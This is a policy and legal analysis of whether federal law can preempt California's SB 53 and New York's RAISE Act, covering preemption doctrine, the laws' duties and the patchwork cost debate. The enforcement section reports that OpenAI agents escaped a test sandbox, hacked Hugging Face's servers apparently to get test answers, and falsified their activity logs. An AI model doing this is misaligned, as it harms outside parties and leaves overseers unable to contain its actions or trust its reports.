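# Federal preemption of state frontier AI laws: the 2025 moratorium, the executive order, and the exposure of SB 53 and the RAISE Act

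## What California's and New York's laws require, and how federal law can override them

California and New York have passed laws aimed at companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models, often called frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) became law in December 2025. The New York legislature rewrote it a few months later, after negotiations with the governor, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, follow those plans, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

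Over the same months, the federal government tried to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate voted down a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in 2025, and that December President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge such laws. Congress has passed little AI law of its own, and in September 2026 the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI statute. Whether and how the federal government can override the California and New York laws therefore depends on the constitutional rules for displacing state law and on what the two laws require.

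### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes the Constitution, federal laws made under it, and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to them. Courts distinguish three kinds of preemption.

In express preemption, Congress states in the statute itself that it overrides certain state laws. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. Litigation under such a clause is mostly about which state laws it covers.

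Field preemption does not require such a clause. Courts infer it where Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly, or the federal interest is so dominant, that states cannot regulate it, even with rules that match the federal ones. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona provision that made it a state crime to break the federal rules on registering as an alien, although the state had only copied a federal duty.

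Conflict preemption overrides a state rule when nobody can obey both it and a federal rule, or when it obstructs the federal rule's purpose. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), state law required makers of generic drugs to strengthen their warning labels, but federal law barred them from changing the labels on their own, so the state requirement was preempted. *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) involved a federal safety standard from the 1980s that let carmakers choose among airbags and other restraints. The Court rejected a lawsuit claiming that a car without an airbag was defective, because a win for the plaintiff would have removed that choice and so obstructed the standard's purpose.

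Federal preemption currently offers little basis for challenging SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Congress has passed no statute on frontier models, so there is no express preemption clause, no federally occupied field, and no federal duty that a developer would violate by publishing a safety plan under either state law. Whether federal agencies could issue preemptive rules under their existing powers is disputed. Since *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947), courts have presumed that Congress does not intend to override the states' traditional powers over health and safety unless that purpose is clear. This presumption matters most for field and conflict preemption. In a 2016 case about Puerto Rico's debts, the Supreme Court declined to apply it because the statute contained an express preemption clause.

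If Congress legislates, the effect on state laws will depend largely on whether it sets a floor or a ceiling. A federal floor is a minimum that lets stricter state laws stand. The federal minimum wage works this way, and many states require more. A federal ceiling overrides stricter state laws. For medical devices, Congress barred states from imposing any safety requirement "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court held that this clause covered ordinary tort lawsuits as well as state statutes and regulations. Ceilings often come with a savings clause, which lists the state laws Congress leaves alone.

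Suppose Congress required developers to report safety incidents within 15 days. California has a 15-day deadline and New York has a 72-hour one. Both would remain in force if the federal rule were a floor. A ceiling worded like the medical device clause would preempt New York's deadline but probably not California's, because a state duty identical to the federal one is neither different nor additional.

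A moratorium bans certain state rules for a fixed time, and may do so without putting a federal rule in their place. The Constitution limits such bans. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorize sports betting. The Court held that Congress may regulate private parties, and displace state law in doing so, but may not issue direct orders to state legislatures. A ban on state AI laws is more likely to survive a constitutional challenge if a court can read it as giving developers a federal right to operate free of certain state rules.

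The president cannot preempt state law by order alone. Article VI does not list presidential orders among the sources of supreme law, and *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), which ended President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, confirmed that an order needs authority from Congress or the Constitution. In the closer case of *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush's memorandum telling state courts to give effect to a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not override Texas's rules of criminal procedure.

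The president can override state law in two situations. Congress can delegate power to the president, and an order within that delegation carries the force of the statute. The president also has his own powers in foreign affairs. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court held that agreements between the president and European governments over Holocaust-era insurance claims displaced a California statute requiring insurers to disclose old policies. A purely domestic order on AI has no such basis. It can tell the Justice Department to sue, tell agencies to draft rules, or attach conditions to grants where Congress has allowed them, but signing it leaves SB 53 enforceable.

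### Whom the laws cover

The two laws share most of their definitions, often word for word. The enacted text of SB 53 is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, a public archive of AI laws. The amended New York text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which repealed and replaced the 2025 version of the RAISE Act.

Both laws apply to a "frontier model," which means a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition, so the threshold measures how much computing went into the model, not what the model can do. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training, usually on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and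 other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier model.

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to train one and intends to use that much computing. A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the heavy duties, and all of the civil penalties, apply to these large developers.

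MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the version of the RAISE Act passed in 2025 also required compute costs above $100 million for a model to be covered; the final text follows California. The act still covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. SB 53 has no comparable geographical limit. The RAISE Act also exempts accredited New York colleges and universities engaged in academic research on AI.

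Both laws center on "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; or evading its developer's or user's control. Losses in share value do not count as damage. The laws do not cover ordinary consumer harms, bias or privacy.

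### What developers must do

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework covering ten topics. These include how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, responds when a model crosses one, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) from theft, and manages risks from using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. New York's wording is a little more demanding. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" them.

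Both laws leave each company to choose its own safety thresholds and safeguards instead of setting a standard, and the state can penalize a company for departing from what it chose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on how California should carry out SB 53, describes this as trusting companies to design and disclose their own practices while equipping public bodies to verify their claims. This approach also makes it harder for a federal rule to preempt the laws by conflicting with them, because the rule would have to conflict with a company's duty to keep its own promises rather than with a fixed technical standard.

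Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far third parties were involved. A developer can comply by including all this in the system card it already publishes with a model. "Deploy" means making the model available to third parties for use, so a model used only inside the company needs no public report.

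For those internal models, the large developer must instead send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. In California the company may set another reasonable schedule if it notifies the state in writing, but in New York the state must agree to the new schedule.

Both laws also forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbid large developers from making them about their compliance with the framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

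*Incident reports.* Both laws define a "critical safety incident" identically. The term covers unauthorized access to model weights that results in death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

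California gives developers 15 days from discovering a safety incident to report it. New York gives them 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require disclosure within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report can be short, covering the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Reports are exempt from public records requests. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary each year starting in 2027, and New York's Department of Financial Services must do so starting in 2028.

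*Whistleblowers.* SB 53 protects "covered employees," those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop these employees from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk or about a breach of the act, and it may not retaliate against those who do. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. The amended RAISE Act has no such section, so New York employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower statute.

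Only New York requires large developers to register. From 1 January 2027, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's name, its offices, three contacts and its major owners (for a privately held company, anyone with 5 percent or more). Developers must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes or the information in the statement changes, and they share the cost of running the program. An office within the Department of Financial Services runs the program and publishes the list of registered developers.

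*Penalties.* In California, the attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The financial services office can itself levy $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement. New York's act does not give private parties a right to sue.

New York also gave its office the power to write rules, including further reporting and publication requirements. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts of California's act let the attorney general revise its definitions by regulation, but under the final version the Department of Technology only recommends changes to the legislature. New York's duties could thus grow without another vote, so a challenger would be contesting requirements that may change, and would perhaps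 have more to object to.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended in 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Covered models | More than 10^26 operations, later training included | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million, with affiliates | Same |
| Territorial limit | None stated | Developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
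| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers, "in detail" |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; more from large ones | Same |
| Internal-use risk summaries | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
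| Recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement every two years, plus a share of costs |
| Civil penalties | Large developers: up to $1 million per violation | Large developers: up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day over registration |
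| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; the office for registration |
| Changes to the duties | By the legislature | By the legislature, or by rule of the office |

### A worked example

Take a developer that trains a model with 9×10^25 operations. That is 90 percent of the threshold, and if the developer stops there and never meant to go further, neither law applies. Now the same developer fine-tunes the model with another 2×10^25 operations. Both laws add the two:

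9×10^25 + 2×10^25 = 11×10^25 = 1.1×10^26

The total exceeds 10^26, so the fine-tuned model is a frontier model in both states (in New York, only if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly there). If the developer planned the fine-tuning from the start, it was already a frontier developer when the first run began.

The company had revenues of $2 billion in the preceding year, so it is a large frontier developer under both laws. It must provide a published framework, the full transparency report at release, the internal-use summaries and the incident reports. New York also requires a disclosure statement. Penalties apply in both states.

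If the company's revenue is $100 million, its model is still a frontier model, but the company is not a large developer. It must still publish the basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, in California, follow the whistleblower rules. It does not need a framework or a New York registration. The civil penalties in both acts apply only to large developers, so the state would have to enforce the company's remaining duties under some other law.

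The result changes if two companies do the work. Suppose one firm trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and releases it, and an unrelated firm fine-tunes it with 2×10^25. The finished model still took 1.1×10^26 operations. But both laws define a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use," and neither firm has used 10^26. On a plain reading, this is a frontier model without a frontier developer, so nobody has to file a report. A regulator might argue that the second firm inherits the first firm's computation, since the model's count includes the original run, but the wording of the developer definition makes that argument harder.

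### Where the laws give way to federal rules

Both laws let the state's office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative route for incident reports, provided that its standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter and that it aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that declares it will use that route satisfies the state's incident-reporting duty by meeting the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard violates state law. New York also requires the developer to send the state copies of its federal reports at the same time it files them.

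This is much narrower than preemption. The state decides whether a federal standard qualifies and must withdraw the designation if the standard weakens. Frameworks and transparency reports stay under state law even if a federal standard covers incident reports. But once there is a federal rule to designate, the clause would undercut the complaint that state laws make developers report the same event under several different rules.

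A closing section of SB 53 provides that the act does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. The Supremacy Clause would have the same effect, but together with the act's severability clause, this provision encourages a court to strike only the preempted part. A more significant provision is that where the act "strictly conflicts" with a frontier developer's contract with a federal body, the contract prevails. A federal agency that buys AI services could therefore use a secrecy term in the contract to relieve the company of a disclosure that SB 53 would otherwise require, without any act of Congress. The provision is narrow because it requires an actual contract and a strict conflict, but California made this concession voluntarily, and the executive branch can use it. The RAISE Act has a severability clause but neither of the other two provisions.

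### Enforcement and alleged violations in 2026

Fortune (2026) reported the first public accusation under SB 53 in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. A watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's published framework called for special safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging research once its cybersecurity risk reached "high." OpenAI had treated the model as high risk, but the group saw no sign that those safeguards were in place before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous and pointed to a clarification in the model's safety report. The dispute concerned SB 53's central requirement, that a company comply with its own framework, and showed a weakness in it, since the company writes the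 text that the state must enforce.

In July, during an internal evaluation of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to get the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concluded that SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law arguably did not require a report. The three laws share a definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three require actual harm of a kind that nobody suffered. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the risk requirement was the hardest to meet. They also noted that public accounts did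 not yet reveal whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

State officials took the same view. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Later that month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. This considerably strengthens the case on deception, but the question of catastrophic risk remains open. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was urging the state to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards.

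Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September. The announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), also restated his opposition to what it counted as three federal attempts to prevent state regulation of AI. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender the profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified.

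Public nuisance and unfair competition law are far older than SB 53 and apply to any business. The Unfair Competition Law also lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes, so the state could in principle use it to sue over a violation of SB 53. If Congress barred only state laws written specifically for AI developers, SB 53 would be preempted, but a nuisance suit over the same conduct could continue. To stop the suit too, Congress would need a preemption clause as broad as the one for medical devices, which the Supreme Court read to cover ordinary tort claims, and no savings clause for generally applicable laws.

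## The argument that state AI laws form a patchwork

Supporters of preemption argue that states are passing many different AI laws, that complying with this patchwork is expensive, and that the expense justifies overriding the state laws with one national rule. The evidence that the laws are numerous, different and expensive to comply with is better for AI laws in general than for the handful that cover frontier developers. But frontier laws deal with dangers that cross state lines, which gives Congress a stronger reason to act on them than on most other AI laws.

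### How many laws the states have passed

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) has quantified the patchwork argument. According to CFO Dive, the trade group lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, counted 1,134 AI bills that state lawmakers introduced in 2025 and 131 that they enacted, or 2.6 laws per state. The 131 do not include SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which became law after the National Conference of State Legislatures last updated the list he used, on 10 July 2025.

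Other trackers report similar totals. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives 1,208 bills and 144 laws for 2025, up from 634 and 99 the year before. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, which speaks for startups, reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states in the 2026 sessions. Fewer bills seem to be passing in 2026. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that New York University's Center on Technology Policy had counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July, against 121 by the same date in 2025 and 159 by the end of that year. The Transparency Coalition (2026), which advises lawmakers who write AI bills, counted only 84 for almost the same six months. CCIA published its own 2026 report on 1 December, but the announcement, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), gives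 no total and says only that nearly every state with an active session introduced AI legislation.

The totals vary because "AI law" has no agreed meaning, and the larger ones include many measures that no AI company has to obey. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) pointed out that very few AI bills become law. On CCIA's numbers, about 12 percent did. Researchers at the University of Florida found that the most common subject of the 2025 bills was government's own use of AI, with 223 bills. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *The State of State AI* (2025), counted only the measures most likely to affect private companies directly and found 210 bills, of which legislatures passed 20. The law firm Taft's running list of state laws on the commercial use of AI had just over 60 entries by August 2026, according to Mondaq. A company with customers in every state would still have to review those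 laws, but there are far fewer of them than the headline totals suggest.

Frontier laws are a very small part of each of these counts. Of the 2025 bills that the Future of Privacy Forum classified, 2.9 percent concerned frontier or foundation models. By the summer of 2026, three states (California, New York and Illinois) had enacted comprehensive frontier laws, and Connecticut had enacted a narrower one. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, withdrew a similar proposal and plans to bring it back in 2027.

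### How much the laws differ

AI laws in general do differ from one another. The law firm Epstein Becker Green, writing in the National Law Review (2026), described a business that uses AI to screen job applicants, write to patients and decide insurance coverage. The business could face three sets of rules at once, though the firm added that all three might come from the same state. Much of the variation follows the subject matter, and Congress also regulates hiring, health care and insurance through separate statutes. A national AI rule would have to be very broad to replace all three sets of rules.

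Companies spend money complying with state laws that differ, but they can obey them all by following the strictest. Laws that contradict each other are a bigger problem, though examples are harder to find. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports one that CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave at a Washington panel in December 2026. He said some online safety rules require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the collection or retention of the personal information needed to do so. This is a fair complaint, but it concerns online services generally, and the executive order includes child safety among the areas that federal law should leave to the states.

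States also copy each other. Brennen found that legislatures passed 14 laws on companion chatbots (programs that simulate a friend or partner) in the first half of 2026, eight in states under full Republican control and six in states under full Democratic control. Most build on laws that California and New York passed in 2025, though the parties disagree about age verification and parental supervision. Many states have also adopted the same model bulletin on AI in insurance, from the national association of state insurance commissioners. Meanwhile, every "comprehensive" bill against algorithmic discrimination introduced in 2025, the broadest and most contested kind of AI legislation, failed, according to the *State Technology Policy Report 2025* from NYU's CSMaP, a research center on social media and politics. In 2026 Colorado cut back its 2024 law of this kind.

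Frontier laws are even more alike. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, reuses the definitions and most of the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, which no other state requires. The frontier provisions in Connecticut's SB 5, a long online safety law signed in May 2026, protect whistleblowers and do little else. Kilpatrick's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation* notes that the state does not require safety plans, model evaluations or public transparency reports.

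| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Connecticut SB 5, frontier provisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | 1 October 2026; internal reporting channel from 1 January 2027 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Same |
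| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year | No |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | None |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes | Yes |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1,000 |

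Law firms have described the same statutes differently. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, wrote that Illinois had added to "an emerging patchwork of state-specific AI laws." Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) called the three comprehensive laws a de facto national compliance standard, and Crowell & Moring (2026) described them as "essentially a national framework." For a frontier developer, a national standard is the more accurate description, because one compliance program can meet nearly all of the substantive duties.

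Such a program would follow the strictest version of each duty. The company would write one framework covering the ten topics that California, New York and Illinois all list, in the detail New York requires. It would publish one transparency report per model and summarize its internal-use risks every three months. It would commission an independent audit each year, which would satisfy Illinois law and break no rule elsewhere. An anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors would meet the whistleblower rules in California, Illinois and Connecticut.

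Suppose the company learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday of facts that make it reasonable to believe a critical safety incident has occurred. A report filed by 9 a.m. on Thursday meets the deadline in all three states that have one. The same short text will do for each state, but it must go to four offices, because Illinois requires a copy for its attorney general as well as its emergency management agency. If the company waits until the tenth day, it complies in California but violates the law in New York and Illinois, with penalties of up to $1 million in each for a first violation. After the fifteenth day, California can seek another $1 million. The developer can therefore comply in every state by meeting the shortest deadline, but one late report can bring penalties in all three.

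Even a careful company would still face some differences between states. It must register separately in New York and Illinois, on different cycles, and pay a share of the administrative costs in both. New York's office can also add duties by rule. State officials may interpret identical wording differently, so one attorney general might decide that an incident counts as "materially increased catastrophic risk" while another does not.

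Illinois has also made it harder for a single federal report to replace the state ones. Like California and New York, it accepts an equivalent federal standard in place of its incident-reporting rule, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the standard must also require independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's own. California and New York could therefore accept a federal 72-hour reporting rule that didn't require audits, but Illinois could not.

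The audit is the best example of a costly difference among frontier laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, requires an auditor with technical expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The auditor may see unredacted documents, although the company can insist that the auditor read them on its premises. The auditor's report must assess whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and evaluate internal controls. The company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. A developer that operates nationally will in practice buy the audit for its whole safety program, so the Illinois requirement will affect how companies in San Francisco document their work. People who object to this are objecting to one state setting a rule for the country, which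 is nearly the opposite of a patchwork.

### What the differences cost

CCIA estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035.

The smaller part, $39 billion, comes from cheaper federal contracts. Washington spends about $126 billion a year on professional services, or roughly $1.3 trillion over a decade. CCIA cited its own research showing that AI makes workers who use it 15 percent more productive, and assumed that uniform rules would raise adoption among contractors by 20 percent. It multiplied the two:

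0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and 0.03 × $1.3 trillion = $39 billion

The estimate also holds only if contractors pass the whole gain on to the government in lower prices. Wagener argued that competitive bidding would force them to.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener started from a projection by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise US GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about $659 billion in that year. The federal government collects about 17.3 percent of GDP in taxes, so it would collect $114 billion more in 2035. Adding up the smaller gains in earlier years gives $561 billion. Wagener called this conservative because Penn Wharton's projection was the lowest of the four he considered.

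Penn Wharton projected the effect of AI on the economy, and CCIA counted all of it as the effect of preemption. The baseline column in CCIA's table includes no AI gain, while the column headed "GDP With Federal Preemption of State AI Regs" includes the entire gain. The estimate of $561 billion in extra revenue is therefore right only if AI would add nothing to GDP for ten years with state laws in force. Wagener himself claims only that adoption "would likely slow significantly." If preemption were responsible for a tenth of the projected gain, the extra revenue would be about $56 billion, and the total savings would be about $95 billion instead of $600 billion. Nobody knows the right fraction, and CCIA did not estimate one.

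*A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), which CCIA published six months earlier, put the savings much lower, at up to $269 billion, with $65 billion from procurement and $204 billion from taxes. Between May and November, CCIA cut its assumed productivity gain for AI users from 25 to 15 percent, which reduced the procurement savings. It also replaced a Goldman Sachs growth projection with Penn Wharton's and changed how it added up the gains, and the tax figure nearly tripled. Both totals depend almost entirely on the choice of forecast for AI's benefits, and neither measures what any state law costs a company.

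Compliance still costs money through lawyers, delayed launches and higher insurance premiums. Schruers argues that these costs weigh most on small businesses, some of which might withdraw from states with difficult rules. That is plausible for laws on hiring or chatbots, which apply to thousands of companies that merely use AI. But the comprehensive frontier laws reserve their heavy duties for the largest developers. CCIA criticized SB 53 for this focus in *Artificial Intelligence 2025 State Landscape* (2025), arguing that small companies can also build dangerous models. That may be a good criticism, but meeting it would mean regulating more small companies.

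CCIA's examples of fragmentation also fit frontier laws poorly. It imagines a contractor having to certify one model for California and another for New York, or to firewall its offices from one another. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require documents and reports, not certification, and a company can mostly reuse these across states. Illinois's audit will add an expense, probably a small one for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue, although there may be few qualified auditors at first.

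### Whether the cost justifies overriding the laws

Even if the differences between state laws are expensive, overriding those laws removes their benefits along with their costs. CCIA's estimate includes the savings but not the value of any harm the laws prevent. For frontier laws, that value is very hard to estimate because it depends on the probability of rare catastrophes and on how much a published safety framework reduces that probability. A skeptic might put the value near zero, but the estimate cannot show that preemption is worthwhile without accounting for it.

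A more basic problem is that many proposals to end the patchwork contain no national rule. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees*, an essay on the New York State Senate's website, argues that the real choice is between state law and "essentially zero enduring federal AI law." Some advocates of preemption accept that description. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy arm of the pro-industry super PAC Leading the Future, told TechCrunch that he supported preemption without new federal consumer protections for AI, because courts can apply existing fraud and product liability law after harm occurs (*The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* reprints the article). This is a coherent argument for less regulation, but it would apply just as well if all fifty states had identical laws.

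Leading the Future also argues that a patchwork will slow the United States in its race with China. The essay replies that China has more national AI regulation than the United States and has been catching up anyway. This suggests that regulation itself does not necessarily make a country fall behind, but the reply is incomplete because China's rules are uniform.

The California and Illinois legislatures accept the patchwork argument inside their own borders. Both bar cities and counties from regulating frontier AI, and the Illinois act calls the subject "an exclusive power and function of the State." But both states replaced local rules with their own. Congress would be doing the same if it passed a statute that regulated frontier models and overrode the state laws.

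Congress could also reduce the differences between state laws without overriding the stronger ones. Alan Butler, executive director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told the December panel that Congress should identify the strongest state protections and match them. A strong federal law would then become the common standard in practice, and ordinary conflict preemption would resolve any direct contradictions. Industry responds that a federal floor would still let all fifty states add their own requirements. Three or four states now have such requirements for frontier developers, but the number could grow, which is a reasonable concern for a company planning several years of investment.

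The best argument for a single frontier rule is that catastrophic risks cross state lines, not that differing state laws raise compliance costs. An AI model that helps someone build a biological weapon endangers people in every state, no matter which state regulates its developer. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, conceded this at the panel. He would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Under that division, SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover the area of AI policy with the strongest case for federal rules, even though they are among the state AI laws that differ least from one another. Fiefia said he still proposed a frontier bill in Utah because Congress had not acted.

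### Who supports preemption, and how positions have changed

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in many AI companies, wants Congress to govern how developers build models and the states to police harmful uses of them. In September 2025 two of its policy staff, Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy, published *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, which Thierer cited in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee. The paper makes a constitutional version of the patchwork argument, that some state AI laws place too much burden on the rest of the country. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, called for "one rulebook" in December 2025. He argued that regulating a model is a federal matter because a company may develop it in one state, train it in another and serve it from a third. He also said that preemption would not apply to state laws protecting children.

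Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan before leaving the White House in August 2025, took a position between the two camps. He criticized California's earlier frontier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, but credited SB 53's drafters with restraint. In autumn 2025 he proposed a federal bill that would temporarily preempt certain state AI laws and, in exchange, impose transparency requirements on the largest developers.

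Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, opposed the ten-year moratorium because it would have removed state rules before there was a national one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the *New York Times* in June 2025 that the proposal was too blunt, and that a federal transparency standard could supersede state laws once it existed. The company endorsed SB 53 that September but said it would have preferred a federal law.

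OpenAI's position has changed more. In March 2025 it asked the White House for a voluntary federal framework that would give participants relief from state AI bills. That August it urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had already made safety commitments to federal or European authorities. A year later, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. The change may be tactical, since a company can support a strong state law now and a national law that replaces it later. But it weakens any claim that SB 53 intolerably burdens the companies it covers.

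State officials of both parties have mostly opposed preemption. Forty attorneys general signed a letter against the moratorium in May 2025, and 36 signed another that November, when Congress considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill. In June 2025, 260 legislators from all 50 states sent their own letter. These officials had an institutional interest in keeping their powers, but they also argued that state law was the only AI law there was. Safety groups such as Encode, which sponsored SB 53, made the same argument against the moratorium.

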